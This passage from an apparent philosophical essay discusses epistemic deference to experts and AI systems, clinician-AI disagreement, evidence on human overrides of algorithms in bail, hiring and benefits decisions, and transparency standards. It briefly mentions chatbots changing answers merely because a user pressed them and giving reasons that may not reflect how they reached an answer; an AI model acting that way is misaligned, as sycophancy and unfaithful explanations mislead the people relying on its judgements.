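Lackey's best-known objection concerns advice that is plainly wrong. Suppose a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morality, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, she has no reason left to reject it. Zagzebski replied that one can stop treating a person as an authority after he says something outrageous. Grundmann is on Zagzebski's side but thinks this reply fails, because someone who has set her reasons aside can't then use them to dismiss the authority.

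He argues instead that preemption covers only reasons belonging to the expert's own field. A layperson can still consider what other experts say, whether the advice contradicts itself, and whether it conflicts with another discipline. She also remains the authority on whether she is in pain. Both philosophers discuss a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. A patient can reject that prescription using arithmetic alone, because nobody can swallow more than one pill a second day and night. If the dose were dangerous but possible to swallow, a patient with only a vague sense that it was too high would have to ask a pharmacist.

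Grundmann accepts this consequence because true statements can also sound outrageous. If 12 metres were added to a rope lying tightly around the equator, most people would expect the gap between rope and ground to be close to zero, but it would be about 1.9 metres all the way round. A person who rejected whatever struck her as absurd would reject some of the most useful things experts could tell her. But his reply works only if she can find a second expert, and a patient in a small town or a member of a closed sect may not be able to.

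Lackey's other objection is that someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that their leaders are the best guides to the truth, because everything she uses to judge them came from them. Jäger answers that a real authority must know more than the person who defers, and racist leaders don't. He concedes that this doesn't help people who pick the wrong authority. Lackey later raised a related problem in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), and directed it at the newer, more limited versions of preemption too. Hexsel has since argued that a sufficiently limited version does not leave laypeople defenseless against predatory experts. The limits would matter a great deal to a patient whose doctor calls abuse a treatment, because they determine which of her own reasons she may still use.

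### What else the person's own reasons do

Reasons do more than raise the chance of a right answer. Dormandy (2017) argues in *Epistemic Authority* that a person who has good reasons for a belief but does not base the belief on them is no longer justified in holding it. She proposes that a person can instead base the belief on both the authority's word and her own good reasons. Jäger adds that people often go to an authority to understand a subject. A teacher doesn't want pupils to discard their reasoning and copy the answer, because then neither the teacher nor the pupils would find out where the reasoning went wrong. A trainee official who adopts every score without comparing it with her own assessment learns little about assessing claims.

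Keren's own defence of preemption is based on trust. Parents who trust a babysitter have a reason not to install cameras as a precaution. In the same way, he argues, trusting a speaker gives us a reason not to guard against her being wrong by weighing all our other evidence. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees and that one can take fewer precautions without giving them all up. He also thinks Keren leaves open whether it is rational to trust the speaker so fully.

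These objections lead to the total evidence view, according to which a person should treat an authority's judgement as one weighty reason and combine it with her others. In many cases, this view and Grundmann's limited preemption have the same implications. On both, the official may rely on facts the system lacks, but should not count the same medical letter twice. The views differ when she has no new evidence but disagrees with the system about the evidence they both have. On the total evidence view, her opinion may then lower her confidence, which is right if her errors on such claims are at least partly independent of the system's.

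### Deferring to an opaque system

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the debate to machines. Lange thinks some AI systems may be reliable enough in a narrow field to count as authorities. But he rejects preemption, the proposal that their outputs should replace the user's own reasons, because he thinks three of the objections to it grow stronger when users can't see how a system reaches its answers.

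A human expert may overlook something a layperson knows, but users of an opaque system with an excellent record may assume that it has already taken everything into account. Members of a corrupt community can sometimes catch their leaders in a contradiction, whereas an algorithm that selects what people read can shape their beliefs without their noticing. Lange adds that such systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. Finally, a doctor who gives up her own reasons in favour of a colleague's opinion can usually reconstruct some of the colleague's reasoning, but if she gives them up in favour of a bare score, she is left with no reasoning.

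Lange overstates the first point in saying that AI will always seem unquestionable. Participants who saw Dietvorst's model make mistakes became less willing to use it. Lange's worry applies better where people never learn whether a decision was right, as with many benefit claims. The second point is weaker for chatbots, which do express doubt and give reasons when asked, though these reasons may not reflect how they arrived at the answer. The third is a serious objection to scoring systems that produce only a number.

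He proposes instead that users defer by default to a system that has proved more reliable, but withhold or reconsider deference if the case lies outside the system's validated domain, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account. He calls this a total evidence view. If none of these conditions applies, though, the user adopts the output, much as a limited preemptionist would.

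Lange expects his account to preserve professional skills, because experts have to stay alert for these grounds. That seems optimistic, since an official can check whether a claim belongs to a type the system was tested on without assessing the claim herself. After a few years of doing only that, she may have forgotten how to assess claims.

### Whether the four grounds apply to human experts

A validated domain is the range of cases on which somebody has tested the decision-maker. If an office has tested its scoring system only on adults with physical injuries, it has little reason to defer to the system about a child with epilepsy. The same applies to a doctor who gives an opinion outside her field. If deference strictly required such testing, people would qualify less often than machines, because hardly anyone has measured how accurate most consultants are, even within their speciality.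 But a consultant may notice that a case is unusual and say so, whereas a simple scoring system will score whatever a clerk types in unless its programmers built in a check.

Signs of bias or recurring error should count equally against an official and a machine, but they are easier to find in a machine. An office can run a thousand files through the system twice, changing only the claimant's sex, and compare the scores. An official given the same thousand pairs would soon realize she was being tested, and her past decisions may include too few similar claims to reveal any bias she has.

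Disagreement from another authority is a reason to pause, whoever the authorities are, but Lange specifies that the dissenter must be comparably reliable. Jäger likewise requires an authority to be substantially more reliable than the person deferring, so someone who is right 80 per cent of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time. The official who is right on 70 per cent of claims is less reliable than the system, so her disagreement alone would not be enough reason to pause. If two authorities agree, it also matters whether they are independent. Two doctors may have trained under the same professor, and two chatbots may have learned from much the same text.

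With the fourth ground, a simple formula has an advantage over a person, because anyone can read the list of facts it uses and see that a broken leg isn't among them. You have to ask a human expert what he considered, and he may include something he barely noticed. Lange suggests giving an AI system the new fact and asking it to update its assessment. This can work for a system that reads whole files, but the experiments on sycophancy found that a chatbot may change its answer merely because the user pressed it.

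All four grounds therefore apply to people as well as machines, although it is not equally easy to tell whether they are present in each. Lange concludes that few current AI systems meet his requirements, which include sustained accuracy and continuing checks on reliability, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close. Few human consultants would meet them either. The opacity of some systems may be a reason to set a stricter standard for machines, but the four grounds alone are not.

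### Whether an AI system can be an expert

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, so people have no obligation to rely on a system merely because its predictions are accurate. But the paper also argues that if a person makes a system part of her own thinking in the right way, the two together can become an expert and an authority.

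Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to a similar argument by Boisseau. They say the comparison with human experts was meant only to prove that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and they suggest that a system may be partly an instrument and partly an expert. Zagzebski requires even less, since she counts thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities in her sense, according to Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority*.

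A driver deciding whether to turn left does not need the navigation system to understand roads. Understanding matters when a claimant asks for an explanation or when conditions change, because someone who knows why a rule works can often tell when it will stop working. But research since Meehl has shown that a consultant's understanding does not make her more accurate than a formula on the cases the formula was designed for. A person and a system together do not necessarily deserve more deference than the system alone. One of the officials described earlier scored 79 with the system's help, while the system alone scored 80, so an office would have to test the pair before calling it an expert.

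### When a doctor and a system disagree

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, distinguish three proposals for what a doctor should do when she and an AI system disagree. The first is that she should defer to the system. Bjerring and Busch think she has an epistemic obligation to do so if the system is superior, though they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens consider deferring reasonable even when doctor and system are similarly confident, since the system has probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

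The second proposal lets the doctor overrule the system, for instance when she can't verify its output, although people who overrule a more accurate adviser often make decisions worse. The third, from Kempt and Nagel, is to consult another doctor whenever the system's output contradicts the first doctor's judgment.

The benefits example shows when a second opinion helps. Suppose a second official, who is also right 70 per cent of the time, decides the 38 claims on which her colleague and the system disagree. If her errors are independent of theirs, she gets 26.6 of them right on average, and the office reaches 82.6 correct decisions out of 100 instead of the 80 it would get by always following the system. The extra 2.6 correct decisions require 38 more assessments. The office gains only if she is right on more than 63 per cent of the disputed claims. She may fall below that if she knows what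 her colleague decided and tends to agree with her, so the office should not show her the first official's answer.

Pozzi and colleagues use an imaginary case to criticise all three proposals. A 75-year-old man with kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding has a small blood clot in his lung. He appears stable, and bad experiences have made him afraid of blood thinners. An AI system that performs about as well as doctors recommends a full dose of blood thinners. His doctor prefers to monitor him closely without treatment. Studies suggest that patients like him may not need treatment, but the evidence is mixed and the guidelines leave room for judgement.

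The doctor and the system have used different information, since the system compares the man with similar patients and the doctor has talked to him. Pozzi and colleagues argue that either side may be wrong, or both partly right, and that one should first find out what kind of disagreement it is. That seems to be the right first step. If the two disagree about whether the scan shows a clot, a second radiologist can help. If they disagree about how likely he is to bleed, the doctor can check whether the system took his history into account. If the question is how much risk of bleeding he should accept to reduce the risk from the clot, the patient is the person to consult, because a more accurate prediction will not settle it.

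### The argument in premises

The case against blind deference can now take a form that applies to people and machines alike.

1. Every decision-maker makes mistakes.
2. Someone can detect some of those mistakes at an acceptable cost.
3. Blind deference lets those mistakes through.
4. Deference should therefore be conditional, meaning that some evidence would interrupt it.

The first premise is true but gives the argument little support. A pocket calculator can give a wrong answer, but it does so too rarely for anyone to gain by redoing its sums.

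The second premise is the weakest, because checking also produces mistakes. Suppose a check corrects a share *d* of a system's wrong decisions and reverses a share *f* of its right ones. If the system gets 80 claims in 100 right, the check gains 20*d* right decisions and loses 80*f*, so it improves the total only if *d* is more than four times *f*. An official who corrected half the system's mistakes but reversed 15 per cent of its right decisions would gain ten right decisions and lose 12. If the system were right 98 per cent of the time, *d* would have to be more than 49 times *f*. The more accurate the system, the better the check has to be, and many individuals will do best to follow a good system on every claim.

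An institution can succeed where an individual fails because it can check the decision-maker rather than a single decision. Imagine an office that handles 30,000 claims a year, of which 600 involve two conditions. Its system is right on 80 per cent of ordinary claims but only 40 per cent of two-condition claims. An official who decides 300 claims a year sees about six two-condition claims and will probably never notice the problem. Now suppose the office has officials decide 300 claims of each kind without seeing the system's score. If they are right 70 per cent of the time on both kinds, and their errors are independent of the system's, they will agree with it on about 62 per cent of the ordinary claims and 46 per cent of the two-condition claims.

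That gap is too large to be chance, even though the officials are less accurate than the system overall and could not safely overrule it one claim at a time. Their mistakes make the comparison less precise but don't hide the difference. The officials might be the ones who struggle with double conditions, so the office would need experienced assessors to examine some of the files closely. If the assessors confirm that the system is at fault, officials can decide these claims themselves and get about 420 of the 600 right instead of 240.

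This would not work if the officials and assessors had all learned from the same defective manual as the system. They would agree with the system's mistakes, and the second premise would fail for the institution too. An institution therefore needs checkers who make different mistakes from the decision-maker. Such checkers can be useful even if they make more mistakes than the decision-maker does.

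The third premise is true of the procedure as a whole, but not of each person in it. A clerk who signs every recommendation does no harm if a colleague reliably catches the errors afterwards. The danger is that the colleague will assume the clerk has already checked.

Most preemptionists could accept this conclusion, since they allow a person to withdraw authority from someone who turns out not to deserve it. It doesn't require the official to weigh her own opinion on every claim. An official who follows the system on all claims except those with two conditions may never have found a mistake herself. Her deference is still conditional, because the office's findings about the system would change what she does.

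### Deference on moral questions

The argument assumes that somebody can recognise a mistake, which is harder when the question is moral. Suppose a man loses his benefit because he missed a deadline while he was in hospital, and the official has to decide whether an exception would be fair. She could ask an experienced colleague or a chatbot. Many philosophers who see nothing wrong with taking a doctor's word about a diagnosis are uneasy about taking somebody's word about what is fair.

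Sarah McGrath gave one reason in 2008, in a passage that Lackey quotes. We identify experts most easily when we have an independent, uncontroversial way of checking who gets things right, and we have no such check for morality. Anyone can compare a weather forecast with the weather, but the official would have to rely on disputed moral judgements to find out whether the colleague is usually right about fairness.

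Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), argues that we have reason not to defer even to a reliable moral adviser. She values moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why an action is right and to work out what to do in similar cases. If an official excuses a man for missing a deadline only because her colleague told her to, she won't know what to do next week about a woman who missed it while caring for her dying mother. Baril suggests that, for some people at least, reaching moral and religious beliefs through their own understanding is an important part of living well.

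In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch bases his case on the people who bear the risk. If the colleague's moral judgement is more reliable than the official's, the official is more likely to wrong the claimant if she insists on her own judgement. Her wish to understand is a poor reason to expose him to that risk. Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey also quotes, adds that if someone who worries about her own bias keeps deliberating, she may only rationalise away good advice.

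Enoch seems to be right about the particular claim, because the man's income matters more than the official's moral education. She can also follow her colleague's advice today and ask for an explanation tomorrow, which meets much of Hills's concern. But Enoch's argument applies only if the official has good reason to think the colleague more reliable, so McGrath's objection is harder to answer. The official might choose the person whose views she usually comes to share after reflection. Lackey's example of the white supremacists shows the danger of this test, since people brought up on bad principles may reflect carefully and still endorse them.

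Calibration is still possible for parts of a moral question. Lackey borrows Alvin Goldman's distinction between the main questions in a field and secondary questions about the evidence and arguments. People disagree about whether abortion is wrong, but most accept that the relevant issues include the mother's rights and whether a fetus is a person. An adviser can be demonstrably good at setting out these issues even if nobody can establish that her conclusion is right. The official can check whether the colleague has the facts right and whether he would give the same advice about a claimant he disliked. If the colleague fails these tests, the official has a reason to rely on him less, but passing them proves little, because a consistent fanatic could pass them too.

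An office also has to act while its staff disagree. Keren distinguishes authority over actions from authority over beliefs. A law that tells everyone to drive on the left can create a new reason to do so, but an expert's statement can't create a good reason to believe something unless the expert already had one. An official can therefore apply the legislature's deadline, so that claimants at different desks get the same treatment, without taking the legislature's word that the deadline is fair.

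## When people overrule a more accurate decision-maker

Someone can accept that formulas usually predict better than people and still have good reason to overrule one. In 1954 Paul Meehl illustrated this with a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes almost every week. A friend who knows that the man broke his leg this morning has good reason to overrule the formula. An override is a decision to depart from a recommendation in a particular case, and psychologists still call a fact that justifies one a "broken leg".

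The friend has good reason to overrule the formula. It doesn't account for injuries, and broken legs are too rare for its designers to have found a pattern in past cases. He is certain about the broken leg, and hardly anyone who has just broken a leg goes out to see a film.

A benefits official rarely learns a fact about a claimant that is decisive enough to justify overruling her scoring system. Suppose the system decides 80 claims in 100 correctly, and that claimants cry at interview in 5 of the 20 claims it gets wrong and 8 of the 80 it gets right. Crying is then a real sign of error, since it occurs in 25 per cent of the wrong decisions and only 10 per cent of the right ones. But if she overrides the system whenever a claimant cries, she corrects five decisions and spoils eight. Because the system is right four times as often as it is wrong, a rule for overriding it improves accuracy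 only if the share of wrong decisions it reverses is more than four times the share of right ones.

### Why people see too many broken legs

An official who looks for a reason to treat a case as an exception will usually find one, because most files contain something unusual. Suppose an official reads about 40 aspects of each claimant's life, and one claimant in 20 is unusual in any given aspect. If the aspects are unrelated, 87 per cent of claimants will be unusual in at least one.

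The system may also have taken the fact into account indirectly. The form may not ask about long stays in hospital, but people who have had one tend to get high scores for difficulty with walking and washing. An official who also adds the hospital stay counts the same illness twice.

Bad overrides are also hard to notice because wrongful payments rarely come to light. An official can easily remember the claimant whose story moved her, but she has no similar memory of the claims that the system got right and she would have gotten wrong.

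The meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues found that clinicians, who can consider whatever they like, seldom beat formulas, which suggests that useful exceptions to a formula are uncommon. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) pooled 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found statistical methods 13 per cent more accurate in the most strictly selected sample. But these studies compared people with formulas, so they don't show what happens when a person sees the formula's answer first and changes it only occasionally.

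### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each tested people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

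The table gives the results as Hedges' *g*, a slightly corrected version of *d*. A negative figure means people with AI did worse than the alternative.

| People with AI, compared with | Average *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The better of the two, where that was people | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
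| The better of the two, where that was AI | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

AI therefore helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. The last row is the most relevant to overrides. A person who has the final say and could accept every AI answer will be less accurate than the AI only if she changes right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones.

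Two tasks from the same group of researchers illustrate the difference. Both used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and AI advice that was 73 per cent accurate. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. On pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

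Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. Malone repeats the point in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. This is a hypothesis, and part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that people who are good at a task can correct more of the AI's errors. If people's errors are independent of the AI's, people alone would get about 15 right of the 27 reviews in 100 that the AI gets wrong, and about 22 right of the 27 birds in 100 that it gets wrong. Someone who does little better than a coin toss on reviews is also right mostly by luck, so she can't tell which of her disagreements with the AI to act on.

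The overall figure is a poor guide to any particular office, because nearly all the variation between results (97.7 per cent) reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. About 85 per cent of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, where combinations did worse (*g* = −0.27). On tasks such as writing or making images they gained 0.19, but with only 34 results, that gain could be due to chance. Researchers also seem to publish studies more readily when they find that AI helps people, so the figure of 0.64 may be too high.

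Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no measurable difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues think giving people and AI separate parts of a task is more promising, but only three of the experiments did this, and their results were too uncertain to show whether it works.

The search covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems in them are old. If newer systems outperform people on more tasks, human involvement will lower accuracy in more offices, as it did in the last row of the table. This is an inference from the pattern, and people may also get better at working with AI.

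### Whether feedback would help

People can hardly learn when to override a system if nobody tells them how their overrides turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. Participants typically did about 30 tasks in a single session, without practice or being told the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback.

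Results tended to be 0.34 standard deviations better with feedback than without it, though the 95 per cent credible interval (a Bayesian counterpart of the confidence interval) ran from −0.01 to 0.69. The difference was clearest where the AI also explained its advice. When people got explanations but no feedback, they did worse with AI than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both, they tended to do better than that benchmark (*g* = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no measurable difference where the AI gave no explanations.

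This makes sense if an explanation gives people something to learn from. An official who sees that a refusal was based mainly on the claimant's age, and later hears that it was wrong, can watch for other refusals based on age. But only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and none of the papers assigned feedback at random, so the studies that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

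In three studies that recorded each answer separately, participants learned over time to agree with a more accurate AI when the task offered useful clues. People can match a better adviser's accuracy by learning to follow it, but to do better than the adviser, they must also learn when it is wrong.

### Judges and the people they jail

Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from bail decisions. In the United States, a judge often decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a score for the defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again.

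If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, the court records can't show which of them was right, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

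*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) relies partly on the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can remove the ten that the algorithm rates as riskiest and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. If fewer of the first group committed crimes, the algorithm chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did.

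In simulations, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. The second figure relies more on estimates, because it requires predicting how people whom the judges jailed would have behaved if released. In the simulations, the algorithm also reduced violent crime and could reduce racial disparities at the same time, which matters because judges might care more about violence or racial inequality than about crime in general.

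These simulations replaced the judge with the algorithm, so they don't show whether a judge who sees the algorithm's recommendation and overrides it when she thinks it is wrong could do better than the algorithm alone.

### When judges override the score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16 per cent of cases. Judges released the defendant in 54 per cent of these, and they overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release. Out of every 100 cases, they were therefore harsher than the algorithm in about ten and more lenient in eight or nine.

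A judge may override the score because she thinks the city jails too many people, even if she agrees about who is most dangerous. The researchers separated this preference from her skill at prediction by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, and 18 per cent of those released miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores and the figure had been 16 per cent, her choices raised the misconduct rate by two percentage points. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, however lenient she was.

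The algorithm would have released some defendants whom the judge jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose that among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80 per cent see misconduct in 14 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent see it in 15 per cent. Extending a line through these points gives an estimate of 16 per cent for the whole group if everyone were released. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers did not have to extend the line far.

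On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done no worse if they had chosen their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, so the weaker judges were probably not just pursuing a different aim.

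### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and the defendants in both groups' overrides looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. The better judges did not have noticeably more experience. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which was the only clear difference in their backgrounds.

The better judges' advantage seems to have come from facts the algorithm left out. To test this, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the same facts the risk score used. The better judges did better than this model of their decisions, which suggests that whatever else they considered helped. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, which suggests that the additional facts only made them less consistent.

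In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants, even though that arrest gave them no information about those defendants.

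These judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, so their "private information" was usually not something they had noticed in the courtroom. The report contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, and sometimes a warning from a court officer. The city could have tried adding some of these facts to the formula. A fact like a broken leg is a reason to override a formula in a particular case, but if the same kind of fact turns up often enough, it is also a reason to change the formula.

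The study can show that good judges exist, but its estimates for individuals were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, even though the judges decided about 600 cases each on average. The city therefore could not use the study to pick the best six or so judges, let them override the algorithm, and require the rest to follow it.

### A trial with a different result

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which a judge received a risk assessment in some cases but not in others. The assessment did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the assessment, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate.

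This does not necessarily contradict the mid-Atlantic study. Angelova and colleagues compared judge and algorithm at the same release rate, whereas the trial counted right and wrong decisions under each system. A score that recommends cash bail too often can do badly on such a count even if it ranks defendants well. The two studies also involved different courts, scores and judges. An office that reads only one of them could conclude that its officials should always follow the score, or that they should ignore it.

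Judges also have reasons other than accuracy to follow or reject advice. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a judge can share the blame for a mistake when the algorithm recommended the decision. If so, a judge may follow advice she doubts and reject good advice when she alone would have to answer for the result.

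Overrides are harder to assess at sentencing because judges may have aims besides preventing crime. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from algorithmic advice. A judge who spares a young defendant may be showing mercy, and a risk score is no test of whether that is right, but a departure that depends on race can't be defended in the same way.

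### Hiring managers, doctors and child-welfare screeners

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could overrule the results of a job test. According to a summary by Angelova and colleagues, managers who overrode the test's recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. If the managers had mostly been spotting talent that the test missed, those who overrode it more often should have hired better people. Some individual overrides may still have been good decisions.

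The evidence on doctors is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues also describe a study by Abaluck and colleagues of guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Measurable differences between patients didn't justify most departures from the guidelines, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Perhaps they know when the guidelines don't fit, though doctors can also be overconfident about themselves.

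In child-welfare screening, people seem to have resisted a machine's mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. The workers saw a risk score for each call, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and found that the workers had been less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

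The screeners were well placed to do this because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. A score that conflicted with both would have looked odd. The study shows that they did not follow the scores blindly, but a decision that agreed with the corrected score was not necessarily right for the child.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. An official with no information beyond what the system used may be unable to recognise even a very bad recommendation.

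### When an override is worth making

The better judges and the screeners knew relevant facts that the algorithm lacked or had got wrong. An official who wants to override her system should therefore be able to name such a fact. A bad feeling about a claim might reflect something she has noticed but can't put into words. However, nobody can check it, and most of the judges who relied on their own impressions made things worse.

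Her office can also find out whether her overrides help by having experienced assessors check only the claims on which she overruled the system. When claims are decided yes or no, an override is right exactly when the system is wrong, so she improves on the system if more than half of her overrides are right. If the system is right 80 per cent of the time, overrides chosen at random would be right only 20 per cent of the time. An official whose overrides are right 45 per cent of the time is therefore much better than chance at finding the system's mistakes, but she would still make fewer errors if she always followed it.

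The office needs many overrides to judge whether an official is right more than half the time when she overrides a recommendation. If 12 of her 20 overrides are right, that is weak evidence, because someone with an even chance of being right each time would do at least as well one time in four. If 60 of 100 are right, that chance falls to about 3 per cent. Most officials would take months or years to override 100 recommendations, but the office can pool different officials' overrides that cite the same reason and learn sooner which reasons tend to lead to correct overrides.

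Requiring overrides to be right more than half the time makes sense only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In the earlier example, a wrongful refusal was five times as bad as a wrongful payment. The official should therefore pay against the system's advice if such overrides are right more than one time in six, but refuse against its advice only if those overrides are right more than five times in six. An office that used one half as the threshold for both would block some worthwhile payments and allow too many harmful refusals.

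Officials also need to learn whether their overrides were correct. Otherwise, an official who wrongly overrides the system because claimants cry will keep doing so. Where the law requires a person to make the final decision, the office can't remove her from the process, but it can show her how often overrides made for that reason were correct. If overrides made for another reason repeatedly prove correct, the office can add the fact behind them to the form, so that the system considers it for every claimant and not only those whose official happened to notice it.

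## Whether machines should meet a higher standard than people

An official who overrules her scoring system can write down why, but if she accepts its refusal of a claim, her office may be unable to explain how the system reached its score. This is especially a problem with deep neural networks, machine-learning models whose rules even their designers often can't read. In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, called it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. That is a higher standard than officials face, since they must give reasons but aren't expected to account fully for their thinking.

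### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, criticise the committee for holding machines to a standard that people cannot meet. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can give reasons for their decisions, but they cannot reveal the mental processes that produced them.
2. Courts and the public accept such reasons as sufficient, even when a great deal is at stake.
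3. Machines can supply explanations of the same kind.
4. The transparency we demand should depend on the stakes, not on who or what decides.
5. It is therefore unjustified to demand more transparency from machines than from people.

They use a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to specify the kind of explanation they mean. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. This explains her behaviour by her beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. The design stance would instead describe how the parts of her brain work together, and the physical stance would describe its chemistry, but someone who asks Mary why she stayed in usually wants to know her reasons.

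Zerilli and colleagues think machines can offer something close to Mary's answer. A car insurer's system might show a driver which facts counted for and against her, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. An office can check a statement like that by rerunning the system with a different figure, but it can't check an official's answer this way.

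They allow one exception, for machines that become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Stricter rules for machines would then probably be justified, because there is little reason apart from efficiency to introduce a machine that is no better than a person. This exception may apply often, since greater accuracy is a common argument for buying such a system.

### How well people explain their own decisions

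Zerilli and colleagues support the first premise with research into judges, jurors and everyday reasoning. A 2018 review found that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors similarly, although nearly all of them try their best to be impartial. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search for precedents to justify it. People also can't keep more than three or four relationships in mind at once, so an official probably didn't weigh a dozen factors together, even if she says she did.

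Group discussion does not always help, because people may accept a reason without examining it. In a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if she added "because I have to make copies", which is no reason to let her go first. Zerilli and colleagues concede that a photocopier queue is not a public committee. The research on publicity is more relevant, though it shows that something influenced judges without their knowledge, not that the reasons they gave were false. This is still enough for the first premise, which requires only that people's reasons often leave out part of what moved them.

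Whether a stated reason must be the one that actually led to the decision depends on what the reason is for. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on transparency than on justifiability, which means helping people understand why a decision is correct. Suppose an official refuses a man's claim, saying that a physiotherapist saw him walk 200 metres. He can reply that the physiotherapist examined somebody else, and his reply is just as good if the official really refused the claim because he was rude on the telephone. Putting the reason in writing also puts some pressure on the official to treat the next such claimant the same way.

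But if she would have paid a politer man with the same file, her stated reason hides an injustice that no single letter will reveal. To find it, the office would have to compare her decisions on many similar claims. Justifications help people contest particular decisions, but finding a bias requires evidence of what actually drives the decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

### Why a judge seems easier to understand

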